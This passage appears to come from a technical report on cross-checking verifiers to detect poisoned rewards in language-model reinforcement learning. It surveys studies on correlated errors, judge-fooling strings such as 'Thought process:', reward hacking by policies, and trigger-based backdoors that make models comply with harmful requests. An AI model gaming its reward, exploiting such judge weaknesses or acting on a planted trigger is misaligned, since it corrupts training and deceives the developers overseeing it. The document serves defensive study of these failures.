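Adding more versions also helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In one illustration, Eckhardt and Lee assumed programs that fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five of them lowered the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have lowered it more than a hundred-thousandfold. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, a majority vote fails more often than a single program, because most of the programs voting are likely to be wrong.

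This model assumes that everyone works in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function:

E[*d*_A × *d*_B] = E[*d*_A] × E[*d*_B] + Cov(*d*_A, *d*_B)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. Suppose methods A and B each have a hard 1 percent of inputs, on which half of its programs fail. If it is the same 1 percent for both, the joint failure rate is 0.0025, as before. If half of the hard inputs coincide, the rate falls to 0.00125. If none coincide, the programs never fail together and the covariance is −0.000025, so two different methods can have fewer joint failures than they would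 if their failures were independent.

A developer should look for a second verifier with different weak points, not just a different author. That verifier also has to be reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if one method is much less reliable than the other, a pair with one version from each can perform worse than two versions written by the better method, even when the methods are very different.

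### Programs written by AI models

N-version programming was long rare because of its cost, but coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 admission tests.

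On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is sometimes enough.

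The researchers also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. Much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which had failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

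Ron and colleagues studied only one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. For each group of programs, they compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five achieved 44 percent of that potential gain, and average reliability rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure fell to 24 percent. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs.

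Different failures can also have the same cause. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 34 partly correct programs with 16 different patterns of failed tests. They read the code and traced most of the patterns to one error, which was to use only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignore how the values were arranged. Two verifiers that disagree on a few test inputs may therefore still share a flaw.

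In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of programs drawn from those written by 14 models and thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were in common use. A pair counted as failing only if both programs failed. On a problem about divisibility, using programs that individually failed on average once in 100,000 tests, pairing a human program with a model program lowered the failure rate most, by a factor of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two model programs.

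The mixed pairs, which combined a human-written program with a model-written one, did well because people and models found different inputs hard. On one problem, human-written programs failed about 43 percent of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, while programs from commercial models failed on those inputs about 2.5 percent of the time. Some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller had described this negative covariance as possible.

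These were three simple problems, and people who now program with AI help may make mistakes more like a model's. The improvement factors can also be misleading. Pairing human programs with those of weaker, openly available models gave a factor of more than 2.9 million on one problem, but Almeida and colleagues attribute nearly all of that reliability to the human programs alone. Still, if a supplier's verifier looks like the work of a particular model, the developer should have a person or a different model write the second one, because asking the same model again with a new prompt will probably reproduce its mistakes.

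### Voting and raising an alarm

When several verifiers disagree, training can continue with the majority's verdict, but this masks the fault and leaves the faulty verifier in use. The alternative is to treat any disagreement as an alarm, withhold the reward and find out which verifier is wrong.

Engineers have long treated disagreement between two programs as an alarm where a safe fallback exists. Knight and Leveson describe how two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected itself after a short delay and the crew relied on backup procedures. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two signaling programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Training has an even easier fallback, since the developer can drop a disputed rollout from the update and lose only the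 computing time.

Two verifiers with an alarm also let through fewer errors than three with a majority vote. On an input where each verifier fails with probability *d*, the vote gives the wrong verdict with probability 3*d*² − 2*d*³. Two verifiers with an alarm miss the error only if both fail, which has probability *d*², and this is smaller for any *d* between 0 and 1. The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, in which 1 percent of inputs defeat half of all programs.

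| Arrangement | Wrong verdict accepted | Alarm raised |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 0.5% of inputs | Never |
| Majority vote of three | 0.5% | Never |
| Two verifiers, alarm on disagreement | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Three verifiers, alarm on any disagreement | 0.125% | 0.75% |

Research on mixing methods also supports using alarms rather than majority votes. Littlewood and colleagues note that using different methods helps when a system fails only if every version fails, but can reduce reliability in a two-out-of-three vote.

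Disagreement between verifiers is valuable evidence for a defender. Suppose a supplier's verifier accepts wrong answers that contain a secret string, and two uncompromised verifiers outvote it. The reward is correct, but nobody learns that the supplier is dishonest, and the supplier may have delivered a hundred other environments with only one verifier each. If the disagreement also raises an alarm, someone will read the disputed response, which contains the secret string.

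The drawback is false alarms. Littlewood and colleagues mention that two correct versions occasionally disagree, and Xin's results suggest that answer checkers disagree much more often. Suppose two verifiers disagree on 5 percent of 100,000 rollouts because of formatting, and a planted trigger causes another 100 disagreements. A reviewer then has 5,100 cases to check, and only about one in 50 comes from the trigger. The developer can shorten the list by converting answers to a standard format before verification, and by grouping disputed responses that share an unusual phrase or tool call.

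The developer needs to examine both the responses that only the supplier's verifier accepts and the responses that only the developer's verifier accepts. The second group matters because a supplier can teach a behavior by rejecting correct answers that lack the trigger. If only the correct answers with the trigger earn reward, training makes the trigger more common.

### What a rewrite exposes and what it copies

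In the experiments, programs failed on the same inputs because their programmers found the same things difficult, whereas a tampered verifier fails because someone planted a flaw. Nobody writing a math checker from scratch will accidentally make it accept every answer that contains one particular eight-letter string. The supplier's tampered verifier always accepts a wrong response with that string, while the developer's accepts it only at its ordinary error rate. If that rate is 1 percent and the errors are unrelated to the string, the two verifiers will disagree on 99 percent of such responses and raise an alarm. A second, independently written verifier should therefore work better against tampered scoring code than against honest mistakes, although none of these experiments included a planted flaw.

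A second, independently written verifier does not help if the poison is in something that both verifiers use. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 42, but the supplier's answer key gives 41. If the developer writes a flawless second checker that uses the same key, both verifiers will reward 41 and reject 42, and they will agree on every rollout. Similarly, a new program that runs the supplier's unit tests will accept any insecure patch that passes those tests. If both verifiers use a numerical tolerance that the supplier set too loosely, both will accept the same wrong answers.

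In the coding-agent experiment, materials shared by every agent accidentally caused some programs to fail. The agents all received the same specification, 15 worked examples and function for comparing numbers. The specification was ambiguous about how to measure certain angles. Both readings give the same result in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes gave different results with the shared function, which made some programs fail. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect shared specifications of causing common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that measures the effect.

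A second team should therefore avoid inheriting the following materials from the supplier.

| Supplier's material | What happens if the second team reuses it | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code, answer parsers and comparison functions | The new verifier contains the same tampered rule | New code by people who have not read the supplier's |
| Reference answers and solutions | Both verifiers reward the same wrong answer | Independent solutions, at least for a sample of tasks |
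| Unit tests and worked examples | Both verifiers miss the same faults | New tests |
| Scoring rules, including tolerances and accepted formats | Both verifiers apply the same planted rule | A separate statement of what counts as correct |
| Sandbox image and test-running software | A tampered program can change both verdicts | The developer's own image and software |
| The supplier's answers to questions | Both verifiers follow the same misleading advice | Answers from an independent expert |

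For some tasks, the second verifier does not need an answer key. When the policy has to solve a system of equations, for example, the verifier can substitute the proposed solution into the equations. If the first verifier's key is wrong, the two verifiers will then disagree the first time a rollout gives the correct solution.

The second team has to keep the task text, because both verifiers must score the task that the policy attempts, but it can write its own specification of a correct response. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers prepared two specifications independently and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote a program. In another project, one author wrote the specifications in three languages, so they were independent only in form. Rewording the supplier's scoring rules has the same weakness. Neither verifier will check for the poisoned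 behavior if both specifications omit it.

The two verifiers can also lose their independence during debugging. A programmer who runs the new verifier beside the supplier's will find hundreds of disagreements, most of them harmless. The quickest way to remove them is to change the new verifier until it matches the supplier's, but this also removes any disagreement caused by a fault in the supplier's verifier. The developer should resolve each disagreement by working out the correct verdict, and record which verifier changed and why.

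### A supplier who expects a second verifier

An adaptive attacker can exploit a mistake that an honest programmer might also make, instead of using a secret string. A supplier can have coding agents write a hundred verifiers for the same task, then look for wrong responses that most of them accept. Numerical precision and edge cases are likely places to find them. The supplier then doesn't need to tamper with any code. If a reviewer finds the flaw, it looks like an ordinary bug, and the developer's own verifier may well contain it too.

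The supplier also chooses the tasks. In the worked example, hard inputs make up 1 percent of the total, and the two verifiers fail together on 0.25 percent. A supplier who raises the share of hard inputs to 20 percent increases the joint failure rate to 5 percent without changing either verifier. A joint failure rate measured on one supplier's tasks therefore does little to predict the rate on another supplier's tasks.

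Training can make this worse. The experiments all used fixed sets of inputs, whereas the policy's responses change during training. If the developer withholds reward whenever the verifiers disagree, a wrong response earns reward only when both accept it. Training then makes those responses more common. Alarms may become less frequent at the same time, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the policy has stopped exploiting the verifier. Knight and Leveson objected to a similar inference in software testing, where engineers had treated agreement between two programs as proof that both were right. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of the rollouts on which the verifiers agree.

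The developer can make the supplier's search harder by keeping the second verifier private, including its method and the model or person who wrote it. A supplier who receives a list of disputed responses with each rejected environment can gradually work out what the second verifier accepts. Telling the supplier only which tasks failed is safer.

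## What can be learned when different kinds of verifier disagree?

Verifiers of different kinds should fail on different inputs more often than verifiers of the same kind. A developer can score the same rollouts with a rule-based answer checker, an execution-based check and a language-model judge, and record every disagreement. One disagreement is weak evidence of poisoning, because verifiers that nobody has tampered with also disagree often. But if a supplier's verifier accepts far more responses that an independent verifier rejects than similar suppliers' verifiers do, the developer has good reason to examine that supplier's tasks. The evidence for this comes from accidental errors and from flaws that researchers built to imitate them, and none of the experiments included a malicious supplier.

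The supplier's verifier alone cannot show which of its verdicts are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Training depends only on the verdicts, so the full log of responses, rewards and weight updates would be the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. Detecting the errors requires another source of information about correctness, such as a second verifier, which is easy to add but imperfect.

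### Recording disagreements

On a math problem, an answer checker can compare the final answer with the key, a program can substitute that answer into the equations, and a judge can read the whole response. On a coding task, the developer can run unit tests, have a judge read the patch, and use a simple rule to detect edits to the test files. The supplier's verifier may still decide the reward while the others run in the background. For each rollout, the developer logs the supplier, the type of task, the stage of training and every verdict, and records crashes separately.

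The useful statistic counts disagreements in one direction:

*D* = rollouts that only the supplier's verifier accepts / all rollouts on that supplier's tasks

The developer then subtracts the corresponding share for suppliers with the same type of task and answer format, scored by the same independent verifier at the same stage of training. The remainder is the excess that needs explaining. The share of rollouts that only the independent verifier accepts needs a separate baseline.

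### Why most disagreements are innocent

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that common rule-based math checkers rejected up to 22 percent of correct answers on a hard set of problems. The checkers rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them, so a baseline from early in training may not suit a later stage. Gupta and Joshi note that in *CompassVerifier* (2025), which developed a model-based verifier, the response was usually wrong when verifiers disagreed. This suggests that the judges were too lenient.

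The innocent explanation for a disagreement therefore depends on which verifier the supplier uses.

| Supplier's verifier | Independent verifier | Common innocent reason that only the supplier's verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Model judge | The judge rejects a correct answer |
| Unit tests | Model judge | The tests miss a fault in the program |
| Model judge | Answer checker | The judge accepts a wrong answer, or the checker rejects an unusual format |

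Verifiers can also disagree because of their settings. Two of the four configurations in Xin's audit were settings of the same library, math-verify, and they disagreed on 49.9 percent of the rewritten answers, all of which were correct. Counting only the answers that a supplier's checker accepts and a developer's checker rejects does not solve this. One of the other configurations accepted every correct rewrite it could read, but math-verify's default setting rejected 22.0 percent of those. A supplier using the more lenient checker would look suspicious to a developer using math-verify, even though nobody had tampered with either.

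A low rate of disagreement can be just as misleading. That lenient checker and a simpler one, which compares cleaned-up text, disagreed on only 0.4 percent of the correct rewrites both could judge. But they gave opposite verdicts on every off-by-one answer when the true answer was 10,000 or more. Xin generated these answers by fixed rules, so the rates on real rollouts will differ.

A verifier that often disagrees with a better one can still train a good model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks and compared their training verifiers with three frontier models. On hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well. Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies. Training with Qwen3 8B, which was judging a policy trained from the same model,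 left that policy worse than before. Agreement predicts training results poorly partly because errors that raise every score in a group equally cancel out in GRPO. However, very weak verifiers harmed training in some runs.

### Finding a planted flaw among honest errors

Suppose a supplier's tasks produce 100,000 rollouts, half of them correct. The supplier uses a rule-based checker and the developer adds a model judge. With Gupta and Joshi's MATH-500 error rates (10.4 percent false negatives for the checker; 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives for the judge) and independent errors, the honest disagreements are:

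- 7,258 correct answers that only the checker accepts (50,000 × 0.896 × 0.162)
- 4,358 correct answers that only the judge accepts (50,000 × 0.104 × 0.838)
- 16,800 wrong answers that only the judge accepts (50,000 × 0.336)

That is about 28,400 disagreements before anyone has tampered with anything.

Suppose the supplier rigs the checker to accept wrong answers containing a trigger, and 1,000 of the wrong answers contain it. The judge rejects 664 of them, which creates 664 new disagreements. It accepts the other 336, which were disagreements before the tampering but no longer are, so the total number of disagreements rises by only 328. If the judge accepted more than half of all wrong answers, tampering would reduce the total.

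A baseline for each task type makes the change easier to see. Suppose 60,000 of the rollouts have whole-number answers and 40,000 have algebraic expressions, which judges find harder to compare. Based on similar suppliers, the developer expects that only the supplier's verifier will accept 1,258 rollouts in the first group and 6,000 in the second. If the trigger appears only in the whole-number tasks, the counts are as follows.

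| What the developer counts | Clean | Tampered | Increase | Cases caused by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disagreements | 28,415 | 28,743 | 1% | 2% |
| Only the supplier's verifier accepts | 7,258 | 7,922 | 9% | 8% |
| Only the supplier's verifier accepts, whole-number tasks | 1,258 | 1,922 | 53% | 35% |

The baseline makes the planted cases much easier to find, although it does not show which of the 1,922 cases they are. A reviewer who reads ten random cases from the last row has a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one response with the trigger, compared with 21 percent for the first row.

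An adaptive attacker can corrupt the baseline. A supplier who provides most of the tasks of one type largely sets the normal rate for that type, and someone who sells through several companies can make the same flaw appear in tasks from all of them. New task types have no comparison group. The developer can reduce these problems by writing some tasks of each type in-house and including them in the baseline.

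### Why nine judges are worth about two

It might seem that a large panel of judges would settle most disputes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as correct. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The effective number of votes is then:

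*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 have 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were almost as closely correlated as those of judges from the same company. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. By that measure, shared difficulty, the cause of correlated errors in Eckhardt and Lee's model, explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

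Many of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, and none came from reinforcement learning. But the same judges provided a similar number of effective votes, 1.99, when they chose the better of two model responses. Kohli's panel contained only language models, so the experiment doesn't show how much an answer checker or a set of unit tests would add. A developer who already has several judges will probably gain more from a different kind of check than from another judge.

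The same formula applies to repeated rollouts of a task. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight rollouts of the same task, although shared task difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, eight rollouts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If the disagreements in the worked example cluster as strongly, the standard deviation of the count for whole-number tasks rises from 35 to about 76. An excess of 664 would still stand out clearly, but an excess of 100 would not.

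### Verifiers that share a rubric

Many open-ended tasks, such as answering medical questions, have no single correct answer. Developers often base the reward for these tasks on a rubric, a list of criteria that a model judge checks one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared the training verifier with a panel of three stronger models that did not affect the reward. Every 25 training steps, they examined the criteria that the training verifier had started crediting since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

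When the training verifier was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The training reward kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

A comparison before training would have given little warning of this. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3 percent of the medical criteria. A developer should therefore track disagreement on newly rewarded behavior separately, because the overall rate includes many responses the policy could already produce.

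The two training verifiers also made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. Both often marked a two-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only one part. Two rubric judges may therefore both give credit wrongly for the same reason.

Better judges will not reveal a bad rubric if they all use it to score. On medical prompts, a panel of three judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong verifier 85.8 percent of the time, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model 78.4 percent of the time. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and little penalized errors. This imbalance was an accident of how people write rubrics, but a supplier could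 leave out a criterion on purpose. At least one judge should therefore score the responses without seeing the supplier's rubric.

### Responses that fool the judge

A response that fools both the supplier's verifier and the developer's judge produces no disagreement for the cross-check to detect, and judges can be very easy to fool. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". Two large open models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accepted "Thought process:" between 60 and 90 percent of the time. A smaller model trained specifically to check answers accepted a single blank space on 66.8 percent of problems from one math benchmark. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced these errors, but majority voting did not reliably do so.

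A rule-based checker rejects a lone colon because it contains no answer, so using both kinds of verifier blocks the crudest of these attacks. That protection disappears if the judge can overrule the checker. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier that sends any answer the checker rejects to a judge. With an ordinary model as judge, this raised the policy's average score on math benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 but took more computing time. They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. After about 450 training steps, the policy learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the fine-tuned judge accepted. The training reward jumped, while the reference reward from GPT-4o fell steeply.

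A malicious supplier could choose a trigger that also fools judges. If the trigger in the worked example raised the judge's false-positive rate from 33.6 to 90 percent, the judge would reject only 100 of the 1,000 planted responses, and the excess rejections would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The supplier wouldn't need to know which judge the developer uses, because the same strings fool many judges.

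A string that fools the judge affects training only if the policy writes it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates how many rewarded responses a weakness would produce at each training step. For one judge and two families of strings, the estimate was below 0.17 responses per step, even using the highest rate at which the policy wrote them, so the researchers did not train against that judge. But a supplier can raise that rate by the way it writes the task text.

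In one attempt to harden judges, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model responses, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments wrong and added them to the judges' training data. The retrained judges almost always rejected empty responses, including strings that were not in the training data, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human verdicts. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody had tested these judges in reinforcement learning.

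*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched automatically for strings that change a judge's verdict. According to Gupta and Joshi, the search pushed false-positive rates above 90 percent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic strings raised the rates less. Retraining the judges on the discovered strings prevented all eight training collapses that false positives had caused, but new searches still found strings that fooled the retrained judges.

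Changing the type of judge may work better than retraining it. Huang and colleagues tested xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The larger version accepted at most 1.1 percent of wrong responses for each of six main types of attack. When they used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy did not learn to exploit it. But they used a fixed list of attacks and did not search for strings that fool xVerify specifically, as an attacker who knew about it could.

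### What to do with a disagreement

A developer can withhold the reward, send the rollout to an auditor or give the supplier's tasks less weight in training, and each choice affects the policy differently.

The simplest way to withhold reward is to give it only when both verifiers accept a response. The table compares this rule with its alternatives, using the error rates from the worked example and again assuming independent errors. *J* is one minus the sum of the two error rates, so a higher value means faster learning when errors are random. The last column shows how often a wrong response with the trigger earns reward after the supplier has rigged the checker.

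| Who must accept | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *J* | Wrong answers with the trigger accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Judge only | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 33.6% |
| Both | 24.9% | 0% | 0.75 | 33.6% |
| Either | 1.7% | 33.6% | 0.65 | 100% |

Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer reduces the reward for the planted behavior but also denies reward to a quarter of correct answers. If those answers score zero, GRPO makes them less likely whenever other rollouts in the group earn reward. The policy may also learn to avoid answers that risk rejection. In *TruthRL* (2025), a model that could decline to answer factual questions declined the vast majority of them when a rule-based verifier set the reward, but not when a model-based verifier did. Dropping rollouts on which the verifiers disagree avoids penalizing them, but the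 policy then learns nothing from the correct ones.

An audit costs more per rollout but provides information the verifiers lack. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small model that had to replace a series of digits. The verifier checked only the last two, and every prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. The model had first learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of its responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to adjust each update so that known errors became less likely, correctness rose to 95.2 percent. Auditing everything raised it to 97.2 percent. A malicious supplier could put a similar hint in a task, but in this test the auditors' labels were always right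 and the exploit was common from the start.

Disagreements can help an auditor decide where to look. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy's own majority vote served as the answer key. Correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. The auditor should still read some undisputed rollouts.

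Giving a supplier less weight keeps its useful tasks in training while limiting the damage from bad ones. With GRPO, the developer has to do this by using fewer of the supplier's tasks or by shrinking the advantages after they are calculated. Halving the rewards has no effect, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which also halves. Gupta and Joshi cite some evidence for partial weights from research on training without answer keys, where only 25 to 39 percent of the answers a verifier accepted were correct. Using that verifier to adjust the weight of votes still improved results, but using it to discard answers made them worse.

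However, a lower weight only slows the learning of a planted behavior. If responses with the trigger still receive higher rewards than the rest of their group, each update makes them more likely, and a long enough run can produce the same result. Lowering the weight is therefore a reasonable precaution during an audit, but a developer who confirms tampering should remove all of the supplier's tasks.

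## Why can a poisoned model pass held-out evaluations?

Comparing verifiers checks individual rewards, while a held-out gold evaluation tests the model trained on them. The developer keeps a set of trusted tasks out of training, scores the model on them at regular intervals with a trusted verifier, and compares the scores with the training reward. If the reward rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the model is learning something other than the task.

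Held-out evaluations work when a flaw changes the policy's behavior on most inputs. They usually fail when a planted behavior appears only with a trigger, because the held-out tasks are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Some of the evidence comes from accidental flaws and verifiers that researchers weakened on purpose. In the backdoor experiments, researchers deliberately poisoned their own models.

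### When training reward and true performance diverge

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can compute a policy's true performance on every rollout, which is usually hard to know. A small language model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each decision depended on up to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program could work out exactly which ones determined each decision. The true score rose when the model cited those features and fell when it cited irrelevant ones.

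The researchers then trained the model with weakened verifiers while the exact verifier also scored every rollout. One weakened verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps, this verifier gave the model a score of 0.940, but the true score on 96 held-out cases had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Training with the exact verifier instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

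Another weakened verifier checked only the decision. The model nearly always got this right, so the reward reached its maximum almost immediately and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The true score ended at 0.714, close to where it started. In both cases the training reward looked excellent, and only the trusted score showed that the model had not improved.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, the padding verifier lowered performance in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the drop relative to exact training was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and several preregistered tests failed to explain the difference. A developer therefore can't assume that a serious flaw will cause a large drop.

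The choice of score can also let a poisoned model pass. When the researchers tested the padding model on real access policies, it had the highest combined score of any version, 0.779, because that score also counts how many of the relevant features the model cites. Its precision, the share of cited features that were relevant, was 0.702, tied for the lowest. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have picked the damaged model.

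### A flawed verifier with normal held-out scores

Zhang (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026) tested how much accidental flaws in unit tests harm a model. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding one using the original tests (about three per task) and the other using a newer set (about 105 per task). Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Before collecting the data, Zhang committed to treating a held-out gap of 1.5 percentage points or more as harm.

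The copy trained with the weaker tests earned 8.37 points more training reward, but on 292 held-out tasks it finished only 0.20 points behind the other copy, with an upper 95 percent confidence bound of 0.75 points on that gap. Both copies had improved during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the stricter tests rejected and found that 47.6 percent were wrong, so the extra reward can't be fully explained by the stricter tests rejecting correct programs.

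The wrong programs had little effect on other tasks because training mostly rewarded mistakes that the model already made. The share of false positives among rewarded programs was already at its long-run level in the first steps. For 9 of the 11 most persistent sources of false reward, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the programs that passed the weak tests before training as among those that passed after it. The mistakes also had little in common, so the model had no single trick to learn and use elsewhere. The largest source produced 55 wrong programs, all different.

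GRPO limited the damage further, because a wrong program that passes gets no larger advantage than a correct one in the same group. The passing programs were all wrong in only about 12 percent of the groups that had any.

The padding verifier did more visible harm because the same trick worked on every task, including the held-out ones, while the weak unit tests had a different flaw for each task. A normal held-out score therefore means that training did little harm on average, but the verifier may still be flawed. A malicious supplier can exploit this by confining the damage to a few kinds of task. If a model went from always passing four tasks in a 292-task evaluation to always failing them, its average would fall by only 1.4 points, which is within Zhang's margin.

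These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly trained for 400 steps. Zhang found that false positives did not increase when training ran twice as long, but larger models may learn exploits that these did not.

### A backdoor planted through the task text

Guo and colleagues showed that deliberate poison can leave held-out scores almost unchanged. They added about 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary mathematics, science or programming tasks. Each poisoned task contained an ordinary question with a checkable answer, but its text made the reward depend on also complying with a harmful request. The unmodified verifier scored only the answer. After training, the instructions at the start of the poisoned tasks worked as a trigger that made the model comply with other harmful requests.

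The table averages their results over five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the three subjects.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed with the trigger | Safety score without the trigger | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| Trained on clean tasks | 15.3% | 31.0 | 40.7 |
| Trained with poisoned tasks added | 69.0% | 30.8 | 40.9 |

The safety score measures both how well the model refuses harmful requests and how well it answers harmless ones. Training on clean tasks lowered it by 1.9 points, and adding the poison lowered it by only another 0.2. A developer who noticed the decline could reasonably blame ordinary training. The task score was slightly higher with the poison than without it.

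Guo and colleagues put the average loss of safety with the trigger at 73 percent, while by the averages in the table, successful attacks rose by 54 percentage points. A request counts as a successful attack if any of eight attempts produced a harmful response, so the risk from a single attempt is lower. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the mean score for harmful behavior rose from 0.05 to 0.35. The trigger text also had some effect on models without a backdoor. On one benchmark, it raised the attack success rate against that model from 2 to 18 percent before poisoning, compared with 59 percent with the trigger after poisoning.

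Four existing defenses did little to protect a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model, reducing the attack's success rate from 68.9 percent to between 56.5 and 61.5 percent. Two add safety text to the prompt, a third fine-tunes the model to keep its internal layers consistent, and the fourth replaces words to which a second model assigns a much lower probability. The last two worked better against a backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. They cut that backdoor's success rate from 78.8 percent to below 30. Defenses that work on fine-tuned backdoors may therefore fail on those learned through rewards.

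The fine-tuned backdoor was also easier to detect without the trigger, because it lowered the model's ordinary safety score by 8.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the backdoor learned through rewards. It generalized less to tests of harmful agent actions and harmful code, which neither attack had trained on, succeeding 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent for the reward-trained backdoor. In a small reasoning model, the attack succeeded slightly more often when the model reasoned for longer.

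The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is easier to spot than a short phrase, even when disguised. They also found the method impractical for tasks such as classification and sentiment analysis, and used it only to make models comply with harmful requests. Nobody has shown that a short secret phrase can work as the trigger when the attacker changes only the task text.

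### Poison that works without a trigger

An ordinary safety test easily exposes harmful behavior that does not depend on a trigger. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models on 64 harmful requests, giving higher rewards for more harmful responses. They tested the models on 820 other harmful requests from two benchmarks, without adding a trigger to the prompts.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave fully harmful responses to 0.6 percent of requests on one benchmark before training and 99.0 percent afterward. On the other benchmark, the rate rose from 3 to 94.7 percent. Across all five models, the rates after training were between 89.7 and 99.6 percent. A developer would need only a handful of harmful prompts to notice a change that large.

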